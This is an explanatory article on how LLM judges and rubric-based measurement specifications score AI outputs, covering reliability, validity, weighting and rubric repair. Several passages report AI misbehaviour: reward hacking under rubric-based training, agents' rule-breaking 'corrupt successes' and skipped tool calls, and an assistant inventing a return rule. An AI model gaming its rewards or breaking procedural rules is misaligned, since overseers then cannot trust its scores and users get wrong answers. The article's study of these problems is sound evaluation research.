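# Measurement specification and judge reliability in the LLM-based evaluation of AI outputs

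## How a model's output becomes a score

LLM-based evaluation uses one large language model (LLM) to grade what another model has written. The grading model, or judge, reads an output together with written instructions and returns a verdict, such as pass or fail. A program then combines many verdicts into a score. Researchers and companies use these scores to compare models, give models feedback during training and label data. Each score depends on the measurement specification and on how well the judge applies it. The specification is a written statement of what to grade, which criteria, evidence and kind of grader to use, and how to turn verdicts into a number.

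### From reference matching to rubrics

The older way to grade generated text automatically was to compare it with a reference answer. BLEU, a 2002 metric for translation, and ROUGE, a 2004 metric for summaries, both count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference. This overlap is informative when a task has one narrow target. It is a poor measure of quality for a request such as a travel blog post, where two excellent answers may share almost no phrases.

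In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested a strong language model as the grader. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then picked the better of two answers. On the first question of each pair, GPT-4 matched the human vote 85% of the time, while one human matched another 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, and including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%.

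The practice spread quickly, with thousands of papers on the subject by 2025. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argued that adoption had outpaced serious checks on the judges.

A single preference vote also doesn't show how an answer did on each quality being judged. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study merged accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that an open-ended judging prompt often leaves the judge to infer the grading policy. These problems led to the use of rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria, usually with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluations by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic verdict covers the whole answer, analytic scores cover several dimensions of it, and atomic criteria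 admit only yes or no. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, uses atomic criteria. Each one targets a single expectation and carries a point value, which may be negative (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

### One answer, three criteria

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI support assistant how long they have to return a pair of headphones. The shop allows 30 days for electronics, but the assistant says 60, in a friendly, well-organised answer of about 70 words. This case extends an example from Roy, Pujari and colleagues' *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics as measurement specifications.

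The shop wants to know whether its assistant gives good support. Good support is the construct, the quality that the evaluation should measure, but nobody can measure it in that form. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) use a four-level scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to describe how such an idea becomes a number. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything that people might mean by good support. The second is the systematized concept, the one meaning that the evaluators commit to, such as an answer that gives the shop's policy correctly and that a customer can read quickly and act on. The third level is the indicators, which make it possible to apply that meaning to individual cases. Here they are the criteria and the grader that issues the verdicts. The fourth level is the resulting scores. *Evaluating Generative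 AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) recommends much the same process for generative AI in general, on the ground that the concepts being measured are as abstract and contested as those of the social sciences.

The shop settles on three criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence the grader needs | Grader that can decide it | Verdict on the 60-day answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer has fewer than 120 words | The answer | A program | Pass |
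| The answer states the correct return window | The question, the answer and the returns policy | A judge | Fail |
| The answer is helpful | Undefined | None, until somebody defines "helpful" | Varies with the reader |

The length criterion needs no language model. A program counts the words and returns the same verdict every time.

The return-window criterion needs a grader that can find the relevant claim in free text, since the assistant might write "60 days", "two months" or "until the end of March". The grader also needs the policy. Sixty days is a plausible return window, so without the policy any grader, however capable, could only guess whether it is correct.

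Helpfulness is harder to score, because two readers who both understand the word can disagree about the answer. One who values courtesy and clarity would pass it, while one who pictures the customer turning up at the shop on day 45 would fail it.

HealthBench illustrates a judge's typical input and output. Its grader prompt is reprinted in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). For each criterion, the judge receives the prompt with the conversation and a single rubric item, and returns an explanation and a true-or-false answer on whether the last reply meets the item. Some items describe faults, so a "true" on those counts against the model. The prompt states this explicitly, presumably because a judge could easily take "met" to mean "good".

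The last step is to combine the verdicts into a score. In the scheme of Looram and colleagues, each criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ and a verdict *v*ᵢ, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is S = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, and the output passes if S reaches a threshold. Suppose the shop gives 20 points to length, 50 to the return window and 30 to helpfulness, with a threshold of 70, and the judge has passed the answer as helpful. The score is 20 + 0 + 30 = 50, a fail. If the weights of the return window and helpfulness were swapped, the score would be 20 + 0 + 50 = 70, a pass, even though the verdicts are unchanged and the answer still gives the customer the wrong date.

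### The judge and the rubric together

Roy and colleagues write J(p, x; r) for the score that a judge J assigns to a response x to a prompt p under a rubric r. In the example, p is the question about headphones, x is the 60-day answer and r is the text of the criteria. The semicolon separates what changes from one output to the next from what stays put through a whole evaluation. (Evidence such as the returns policy has no symbol of its own and has to travel inside p or r.)

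For a fixed judge model J and rubric r, the evaluator is a function from prompts and responses to scores. The same model with two different rubrics is therefore two evaluators. A judge may well give the fluent 60-day answer a high mark if the rubric asks for an answer to be helpful, factual and clear. The same model should fail that answer if the rubric requires it to give 30 days for electronics.

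Similarly, studies have measured fluency, a standard criterion for summaries, in different ways under the same name. Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) compared how studies asked LLM judges to rate fluency on one benchmark, SummEval. The original human annotators had rated five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge prompts used scales that ended at 3, 5, 10 or 100, and mostly presented one summary at a time. One prompt had its own definition of fluency and another had none.

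Two models using the same rubric are also two different evaluators, because the function includes the judge J as well as the rubric r. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) changed only the judge and kept the candidate answers and the main prompt constant. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy ranged from 0.463 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B to 0.900 for GLM-5.1. No judge ranked first on all four datasets in the study.

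Roy and colleagues varied both the rubric and the judge, and measured accuracy against human preferences. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, accuracy ranged from 65.2% to 68.6% depending on the rubric. With the weakest of those rubrics, it ranged from 63.6% to 67.9% depending on the judge. These shifts are small compared with the one on LLMBar, probably in part because the smallest judge here had 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy can also hide differences, because two evaluators may have the same accuracy but misjudge different outputs.

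### Reliability and validity

A person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute. If the readings are 70, 74 and 67, the scale lacks reliability, which is the stability of a measurement when nothing relevant has changed. If it shows 73 every time, it is reliable but reads 3 kg too high, so it lacks validity, the degree to which readings track the quantity of interest.

Now suppose the scale is accurate to the gram, but the person wants to know how fit they are. The mistake is choosing weight as an indicator of fitness, and no change to the scale would fix it. Validity can therefore fail in the instrument or in the decision about what it should measure.

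*Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as a limit on validity, because an unreliable evaluation cannot be valid, though a reliable one can still be invalid. A judge that passes the 60-day answer on the return-window criterion in all twenty runs is perfectly reliable, even if that verdict is wrong.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a valid judge. The verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the construct being measured, and it must change when a minimal edit alters that construct. For example, making the assistant's answer more formal should not change the verdict on the return window, but changing "60" to "30" should turn it from fail to pass. Repeating the runs or finding a second judge that agrees does not test the second condition.

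### Verdicts against gold labels

Measuring how closely a judge's verdicts track a criterion requires comparing them with gold labels, which are verdicts treated as correct for the comparison. Gold labels usually come from human annotators who have resolved their disagreements. In the example, staff who know the returns policy could provide them. This is called meta-evaluation because it tests the grader rather than the assistant.

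Suppose the staff label 100 answers on the return-window criterion, and the judge grades the same 100:

| | Gold label: pass | Gold label: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 85 | 5 (false passes) | 90 |
| **Judge: fail** | 5 (false fails) | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the gold labels on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, or 90%. It passed 5 answers that give the wrong return window and failed 5 that give the right one. Its sensitivity, the share of truly passing answers that it passes, is 85/90, or 94%. Its specificity, the share of truly failing answers that it fails, is 5/10, or 50%, so despite 90% agreement it passes half of the answers that give the wrong window. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 72%.

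Cohen's kappa (κ) brings out the same weakness by allowing for luck. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance if judge and gold labels kept their pass rates but had no connection with each other:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Both pass 90% of the answers, so their expected agreement by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A program that passed every answer without reading it would also reach 90% agreement, but with a kappa of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%. If half of the 100 answers had been wrong and the errors were split evenly between false passes and false fails, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. An agreement rate therefore means little without the pass rates, and a real judge's kappa is also hard to interpret without them.

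Researchers disagree about which statistic to report. Thomas and colleagues consider kappa probably the most common choice for verdicts on single outputs. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, changes with the pass rate, and corrects for chance in a setting where the right answer is already known. They prefer balanced accuracy because most evaluations compare models, and a judge multiplies the true difference between two models by a constant factor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

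In the table, that factor is 0.94 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.44. (It equals kappa here only because the judge and the gold labels have the same pass rate.) If one assistant states the right window in 90% of its answers and another in 70%, this judge would score them at about 90% and 81%, reducing the 20-point gap to about 9. Inverting the relation gives a corrected score if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both assistants.

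The choice of statistic can change which judge an evaluator selects. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 83 of 1,000 outputs broke a rule. One judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 clean outputs, while a second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The first judge has lower plain accuracy (0.85 against 0.90) but higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Which judge is better depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Using balanced accuracy is also a decision about that comparison, because it gives the two error rates equal weight.

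### Separate failures, separate tests

The central claim about this whole arrangement is that the specification and the judge can fail separately, and so need separate tests.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) documents a failure of the specification. Teams of three AI agents planned a trip, and one agent had the wrong destination in its instructions. The judge was instructed to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it flagged planners that mentioned the wrong city without believing it, such as one pointing out that the booking was for Lisbon and the task was for Barcelona. When the agents could read each other's full messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. This looked like an error spreading through the team, but the count included agents that were reporting the error.

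Three judges from three vendors then relabelled the saved outputs, separating claims an output asserts from claims it attributes to someone else. The increase reappeared, at 0.20, when the count included both, but vanished when it included only assertions (−0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The two counts used the same labels and differed only in how they defined a hallucination. Human annotators have not yet checked the labels, but labelling errors would not explain why the same labels support opposite conclusions.

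The judge can also fail when the criterion is clear. Whether a solution to a maths problem is correct leaves little room for interpretation, yet Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. When GPT-4 first worked out its own solution and then received that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The model is long out of date and the sample is tiny, but the criterion stayed the same throughout while the procedure and the evidence in the prompt changed.

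*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet task with the criterion that no other sheet is modified, and a solution that restyles a header on another sheet. The criterion doesn't specify whether restyling counts as modifying, so the verdict depends on which model judges the solution. Someone who saw only that two judges disagreed might well blame the judges, but the remedy is to state in the criterion whether formatting changes count. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that when a score changes after the judge is replaced, accuracy alone cannot identify the cause.

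## What a measurement specification must state

A complete measurement specification states the object graded, the criteria and their scope, the admissible evidence, the type of grader, the weights, the pass threshold, and how to treat ties and missing outputs. If it omits any of these, the judge or scoring program will apply a rule that the specification's writers did not choose. Leaving a word such as "modifying" undefined has the same effect, because part of the verdict then depends on how each judge interprets the word.

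### The AsymmetryZero contract

Looram and colleagues store these decisions in an "evaluation contract". Each task has its own contract, which contains the model's prompt, an optional reference file, a list of criteria, a pass threshold and optional metadata. Each criterion has a weight, a grader type and a text field. If the type is ExactMatch, the field holds a reference answer, and a program compares it with the output's final answer. If the type is llm-judge, the field holds an instruction, and each judge returns pass or fail.

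Several judges can vote on one criterion. Let Jᵢ be the jury for criterion *i*, and let vᵢⱼ be 1 if judge *j* passes the output and 0 if not. The combined verdict is

v̂ᵢ = 1 if Σⱼ vᵢⱼ > |Jᵢ| / 2, and 0 otherwise.

This is a strict majority, so three votes out of five pass the output but two out of four do not. The program rescales the weights to add up to 100 and applies the scoring rule from the previous section to the combined verdicts. An output passes if S = Σ wᵢv̂ᵢ reaches the threshold τ.

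To write its own contract, the shop first has to replace the undefined criterion "the answer is helpful". It divides those 30 points between two narrower criteria and keeps the threshold at 70:

| Criterion | Grader | Weight | Votes on the 60-day answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has fewer than 120 words | Program | 20 | – | 1 |
| Gives 30 days as the return window for electronics | Three judges | 50 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
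| Tells the customer how to start a return | Three judges | 15 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Addresses the customer politely | Three judges | 15 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The score is 20 + 0 + 15 + 15 = 50, a fail. The shop had to add a third grader type to the format, because a word count is neither an exact match nor a judge's decision. It also had to write the 30-day rule into the instruction rather than rely on the reference file, because a judge receives only the task, the output and the instruction.

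A measurement specification with every field filled in can still be wrong. In an example from Looram and colleagues, the prompt asks a model to evaluate the third cohomology group of a Lie algebra. The criterion requires a proof that Y is a cocycle, but the prompt never mentions Y. All five judges on the stronger jury nevertheless agreed that the answer failed.

### Object, scope, evidence and grader

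The contract applies to the final submission. An assistant that guesses "30 days" without opening the returns policy would therefore get full marks, although its next guess may be wrong. The alternative is to grade the trajectory, the full record of the steps and tool calls that led to the answer.

Whether rule-breaking runs count as successes can change a ranking. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state but breaks a rule on the way. Corrupt successes made up 76% of a Mistral model's successes on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks, against about 27% for GPT-5. Counting only successes that broke no rule changed the ranking, putting Kimi-K2-Thinking (0.27) ahead of the Mistral model (0.16).

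Not every broken rule matters equally. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score, and found a procedural violation in 48 of them. In one violation it describes, an agent stated that $248 + $259 = $507 without calling the required calculator. The sum is correct, so whether the run should lose points depends on whether the evaluator cares about this one answer or about the habit of skipping the calculator.

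Scope determines which outputs a criterion applies to. Suppose a criterion checks whether an assistant states the return window, and a customer asks about opening hours. A judge that can only answer pass or fail must either credit the assistant for a return window it never gave or penalise it for leaving one out. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets built by AI agents, has 93 criteria that apply to every task and 36 that apply only under certain conditions. When a criterion does not apply, its weight goes to the others in its category. Roy and colleagues get a similar result with an applicability gate, a clause in the criterion that states when the criterion applies.

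Evidence must be available to the judge as well as relevant. Roy and colleagues check whether a judge can decide each criterion from the prompt, the response and any supplied context. If the shop doesn't specify which evidence to use, one judge may rely on what return policies usually allow and another on an outdated web page. They can then disagree even if neither reasons badly.

The grader type can also change what a criterion means. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write checks for model outputs, on a task that involved extracting well-known names from tweets without hashtags. EvalGen turned the no-hashtag criterion into a program that looked for the # character. That suited one participant, who was happy to see "Nike" extracted from "#Nike". Another participant wanted no names taken from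 hashtags, which the program could not enforce.

### Weights, thresholds and requirements

Under the shop's contract, an answer with the wrong return window fails even if it meets every other criterion, because it scores only 50. In general, failing criterion *i* is enough to fail an answer only if wᵢ > 100 − τ.

Adding criteria can easily remove this protection. Suppose the shop adds four criteria on tone and layout, such as a greeting and a friendly closing, at 20 points each. The raw weights now total 180, and the program rescales them. If the 60-day answer meets all four new criteria, it scores 130/180, or 72 out of 100, and passes. The points for tone and layout have made up for a factual error, though nobody decided that the return window should matter less. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this effect compensation.

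*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines failure score retention as the largest share of the score that an output can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. In the example, with the return window as the only core criterion, failure score retention rises from 50% to 72%. The paper also compares the order of the weights in expert-written rubrics with the view of a panel, five expert personas simulated by a language model, on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. Because the panel was simulated, these ten rubrics are worth rechecking, but the result does not prove that the experts were wrong.

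Even equal weights can let minor criteria outweigh correctness. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria have a similar effect, because a requirement stated in three criteria counts three times.

Their remedy is to ask a language model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders. A matrix records the results: α if the row's criterion wins both times, 1/α if it loses both times, and 1 otherwise. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. If the return window beats the next step, and both beat politeness, then α = 3 gives

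| | Window | Next step | Politeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Window** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| **Next step** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.28 |
| **Politeness** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.14 |

On six sets of preference comparisons, these weights did better than equal ones. They still depend on α, which somebody has to choose.

*MBABench-2.0* prevents dilution more simply, by giving each category a fixed share of the score. Under that rule, the four new criteria would have shared the points for tone and layout, and the return window would have kept its 50.

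Even with good weights, an output can make up for failing one criterion by doing well on others, so a requirement needs a separate rule. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, separates mandatory criteria from good-to-have ones. A B+ response should meet all of the mandatory criteria and three or four of the five good-to-have ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the content score to zero if an output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The AsymmetryZero contract has no field for such a rule, so the shop would have to add one stating that an answer with the wrong return window fails regardless of its score.

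The argument against strict requirements is that they also magnify the judge's mistakes. The judge in the previous section wrongly failed about 6% of correct answers. If an answer had to meet three requirements, and the judge made independent errors at that rate on each, about one flawless answer in six would fail. Strict requirements therefore suit a small number of criteria that the judge can decide reliably.

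The shop should justify the threshold separately and set it before seeing any scores. The original 60-day answer fails with a threshold of 70 but would pass with a threshold of 50, so anyone who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could decide whether the answer passes.

### Ties and missing outputs

Under a strict majority, a tie counts as a fail. This is cautious when the criterion describes something good, but lenient when it describes a fault, such as "the answer gives a false return window", because a fail then means that the jury has not found the fault.

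An odd number of judges prevents ties only if they all vote. Looram and colleagues' rule drops unusable votes, so a jury of five could still split 2–2, although no votes were missing in their experiments. Missing votes may also follow a pattern. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them.

Missing outputs can matter more. Looram and colleagues gave 75 tasks to each of four models, but many attempts produced nothing to grade, partly because of a limit of ten turns. They calculated pass rates over the graded tasks only. The last column below counts every missing output as a fail instead:

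| Model | Graded tasks | Passes | Pass rate on graded tasks | Pass rate on all 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 15 | 32.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63 | 14 | 22.2% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 6 | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 65 | 4 | 6.2% | 5.3% |

Gemini's lead over Claude shrinks from ten points to about one.

Benchmarks follow opposite rules for missing or unreadable answers. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong. This keeps the denominator the same for every model and stops a model from gaining by skipping hard questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, excludes failed calls and unreadable replies and reports them separately. Excluding them is sensible when the cause is a rate limit or a network fault, which is not evidence about a model's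 clinical knowledge.

How much a refusal lowers a score also depends on how the benchmark combines results. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) counts refusals as failures because its questions are basic and harmless. Claude Fable 5.2 refused in only 0.6% of attempts but lost 2.5 points, because each family of questions requires 16 successes in a row.

Whichever rule applies, the results report should give the number of missing outputs and their causes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model, Foundation-Sec, that scored 1.0% on a test where the median for comparable models was 91.9%. The prompt template had caused it to return nothing on 490 of 500 questions. A reader who saw only the score would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about cybersecurity.

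### Kinds of rubric and criterion

The shop's contract is a rubric for one task, since "30 days" is the right answer only for electronics. Roy and colleagues study policy rubrics, which apply to many prompts. A policy version of the criterion might read, "The answer gives the return window that the supplied policy sets for this product." This version would also work for shoes and fridges, and if the shop moved to 45 days, it would update only the policy document instead of every contract. But the judge now has to find the right line in the policy, and it may pick the wrong one. A flaw in a policy rubric also affects everything graded with it.

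*From Structure to Validity* (2026) defines an atomic criterion as one that contains exactly one requirement that an output can fail independently. A compound criterion contains several. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) tested how combining requirements in one criterion affects scores, using HealthBench Professional, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They split each compound criterion worth P points into N criteria worth P/N points each, and had the same judge grade the same responses again.

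An "at least one of the following" criterion gives full credit for a single item, so splitting it into separate criteria lowers the score. On the affected conversations, the score fell by 8.4 points with one judge and 15.9 with another. An "all of the following" criterion gives no credit unless the response meets every item, and splitting these raised scores by 18.9 points. If the judge had only become stricter or more lenient, both scores would have moved in the same direction. The ranking of six models did not change.

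Dixit and Hosseini recommend atomic criteria, but they accept that an author may have intended to combine several requirements in one criterion. If the shop wants an answer to include a phone number or an email address, the customer needs only one, so splitting the criterion would penalise a good answer.

A judge can also miss omissions if the wrong text is split into claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared ways of judging an answer against a reference text. Splitting the answer into claims worked poorly when the label depended on completeness, presumably because an answer's own claims don't reveal what it left out. Splitting the reference into claims and checking whether the answer covered each one was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than a single overall judgment on one dataset, ASQA. It used 28–29% more tokens.

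The last choice is between a binary verdict and a graded scale. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, agreement between people and LLM judges was about 20 percentage points higher with two possible verdicts than with three. Part of that gain is probably automatic, because two categories leave fewer ways to disagree. Binary verdicts also discard information. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that counting satisfied criteria produces many ties, and four equally weighted criteria allow only five different scores.

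A graded scale separates outputs more finely, but its range affects the result. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that people and models agreed most closely on the 0-to-5 scale. The shop can score the return window as simply right or wrong. Explanations vary in how clear they are, so a graded scale may suit clarity better if the rubric describes each level.

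### From a concept to criteria

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work that connects the previous section's four levels, from a background concept to a score. Systematization narrows the concept to an explicit definition, with indicators and a statement of how they combine. Operationalization turns this into instruments, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules. Application uses the instruments on a chosen sample of outputs, and interrogation checks whether the results are valid.

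The main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators first choose the groups, then use research in fields such as sociolinguistics to identify demeaning patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The measurement is the number of times these patterns occur. The evaluators decide who should do the counting only after they have defined what to count. If a colleague objects that the list leaves out slurs, the evaluators have to change the definition, because better annotators would not help. If a bug leaves one pattern out of the total, they can keep the definition but need to fix the instrument.

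Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often skip the first step and go straight from a broad concept to an instrument. They favour keeping the steps apart partly because it lets people without technical skills take part. The shop's customer-service staff, for example, can debate whether good support includes telling people how to start a return, even if none of them could check a scoring program. Wallach and colleagues also argue that testing against labelled data is not enough, because it covers only one narrow sense of validity.

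Different people also propose different criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria, first from a prompt alone and then after reading three outputs. The experts drew on professional standards. One dietitian, for example, wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared more about layout, cost and plain language, while the models mostly restated the prompt. The criteria sometimes conflicted. One model's criteria called for an explanation of the glycemic index, but a dietitian wanted the term left out.

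In the EvalGen study, people changed their criteria as they read outputs, an effect Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, then relaxed this to most names after seeing what the model produced. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs but could not discover those criteria without grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs.

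Criteria drift can improve an evaluation or lower its standards. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, one expert filled a real gap by adding a criterion that ruled out the paleo diet after an output recommended it. But experts, lay users and models also began to write criteria around features that the outputs already had, which the researchers compare to overfitting. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing outputs and, if resources allow, review the criteria afterwards. They did not test whether this procedure produces better scores, and the models they used dated from 2024 and had minimal instructions.

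Other work supports using outputs earlier. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that rubrics a model writes from the prompt alone can make a judge less accurate. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from outputs. Attune also compares outputs with one another, because a scoring rule has to separate one score from the next and cover every case.

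The two approaches are compatible if the shop keeps a record of its changes. Its staff can write down the requirements they already know, such as the 30-day rule, then revise the other requirements after reading a sample of answers. Each revision creates a new version of the specification. To compare last month's assistant with this month's, the shop has to grade both sets of answers under the same version.

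## How to test a specification before using its scores

The scores a rubric produces do not show whether the rubric is good. Suppose the shop rewrites its criteria and the assistant's average score rises from 60 to 80. Good answers that wrongly failed under the old criteria may now pass, or the new criteria may be easier to meet. A fall in the average is just as ambiguous, because stricter grading is not always more accurate.

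Training can push scores and quality in opposite directions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for meeting rubric criteria, then compared it with the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria that credit an answer for including something. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same split in medical consultations. The judges without a rubric were also language models and could be mistaken, but a rising score was clearly not enough to show that the answers had improved.

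### Reading the rubric on its own

The easiest test to run uses only the rubric's text and weights. Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics and damaged copies of them in eight known ways, such as deleting criteria, merging them or making their wording subjective. They then computed 17 measures of each rubric, including how many simulated experts considered each criterion essential. A simple classifier used the changes in these measures to identify the type of damage and was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

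Asking a model to find the fault worked less well. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right fault, or correctly reported none, in 56.7% of cases. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a team relying on its reviews would spend much of its time on false alarms.

The classifier is limited because it compares each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, and the shop has no perfect original. Some measures also improve after bad edits. For example, merging several criteria into one raised the rubric's average relevance, because each merged criterion related to more of the task.

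### Four defects in a grid of verdicts

Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that a rubric's important defects appear only when a judge applies it to real attempts at the task. Their method, RubricCraft (October 2026), arranges the verdicts in a matrix V with one row per criterion and one column per attempt. An entry is 1 if the attempt meets the criterion and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three versions of the shop's assistant answer the question about headphones. Answer A says 30 days. Answer B correctly gives 14 March as the customer's last day for a return but doesn't mention 30 days. Answer C says 30 days and adds an invented rule that the shop won't take back opened headphones. Answer C also tells the customer to "get in touch" to start a return, which the judge accepts in some runs and rejects in others.

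| Criterion and points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has fewer than 120 words (20) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 30 days as the return window for electronics (50) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tells the customer how to start a return (15) | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Addresses the customer politely (15) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **100** | **50** | **100 or 85** |

With a threshold of 70, the correct answer B fails and the misleading answer C passes. The grid contains all four of the defects that RubricCraft looks for:

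- **Unfair:** attempts that do what the task requires still fail the criterion. The return-window criterion is unfair to B. Many failures on one criterion are a reason to look closer, but the criterion may just be hard. RubricCraft re-examines the evidence for each fail to decide whether the fault lies with the attempt or the criterion.
- **Incomplete:** attempts differ in a way that matters, but no criterion covers the difference. Nothing in the rubric penalises C's invented rule. In the paper's spreadsheet example, one attempt calculates totals with formulas and another pastes in the same numbers, which won't update if the data changes. Both get the same score.
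- **Non-discriminative:** every attempt gets the same verdict, so the row is constant. The length and politeness criteria separate none of these answers. This is only a warning sign, because a necessary requirement, such as not revealing another customer's address, may also have a constant row.
- **Non-checkable:** the judge cannot base its verdict on the available evidence. The sign is a verdict that changes when the judge runs again or reads a reworded criterion. "How to start a return" has this problem until the shop says how specific the instructions must be.

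The idea comes from program analysis, where researchers infer or check a specification by observing many programs that should follow it. *Who Validates the Validators?* describes the closest precedent for rubrics, which is criteria drift. RubricCraft automates the process by using differences between attempts instead of a person's grades.

### The repair loop

RubricCraft can start from an existing rubric or write a first draft. It then works through four steps:

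1. **Solve.** AI agents attempt the task with different models and settings. The attempts should vary in quality, because if all of them are excellent or all are poor, most rows become constant and reveal little.
2. **Grade.** A judge fills in the grid and gives its evidence for each verdict.
3. **Analyse.** Another agent compares the attempts, lists the defects and estimates how much each one affects the score.
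4. **Repair.** A final agent rewrites unfair or uncheckable criteria, adds missing ones and merges or removes redundant ones. The total number of points stays the same.

The judge then grades the same saved attempts with the new rubric, so any systematic change in their scores comes from the rubric. The loop ends when the rubric works for most attempts and any remaining defect has little effect on the score, or when no rounds are left. RubricCraft then freezes the rubric for later evaluations.

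In the example, the repaired return-window criterion would accept either the 30-day period or the correct last day. A new criterion would prohibit the answer from adding conditions that are not in the policy. B would now pass, and C would lose points for inventing a rule.

### Results on spreadsheet tasks

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on SpreadsheetBench v2. The tasks in this benchmark are complete workbooks with parts removed or errors added (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*). The benchmark's own program compares the cells of each submission with a reference workbook.

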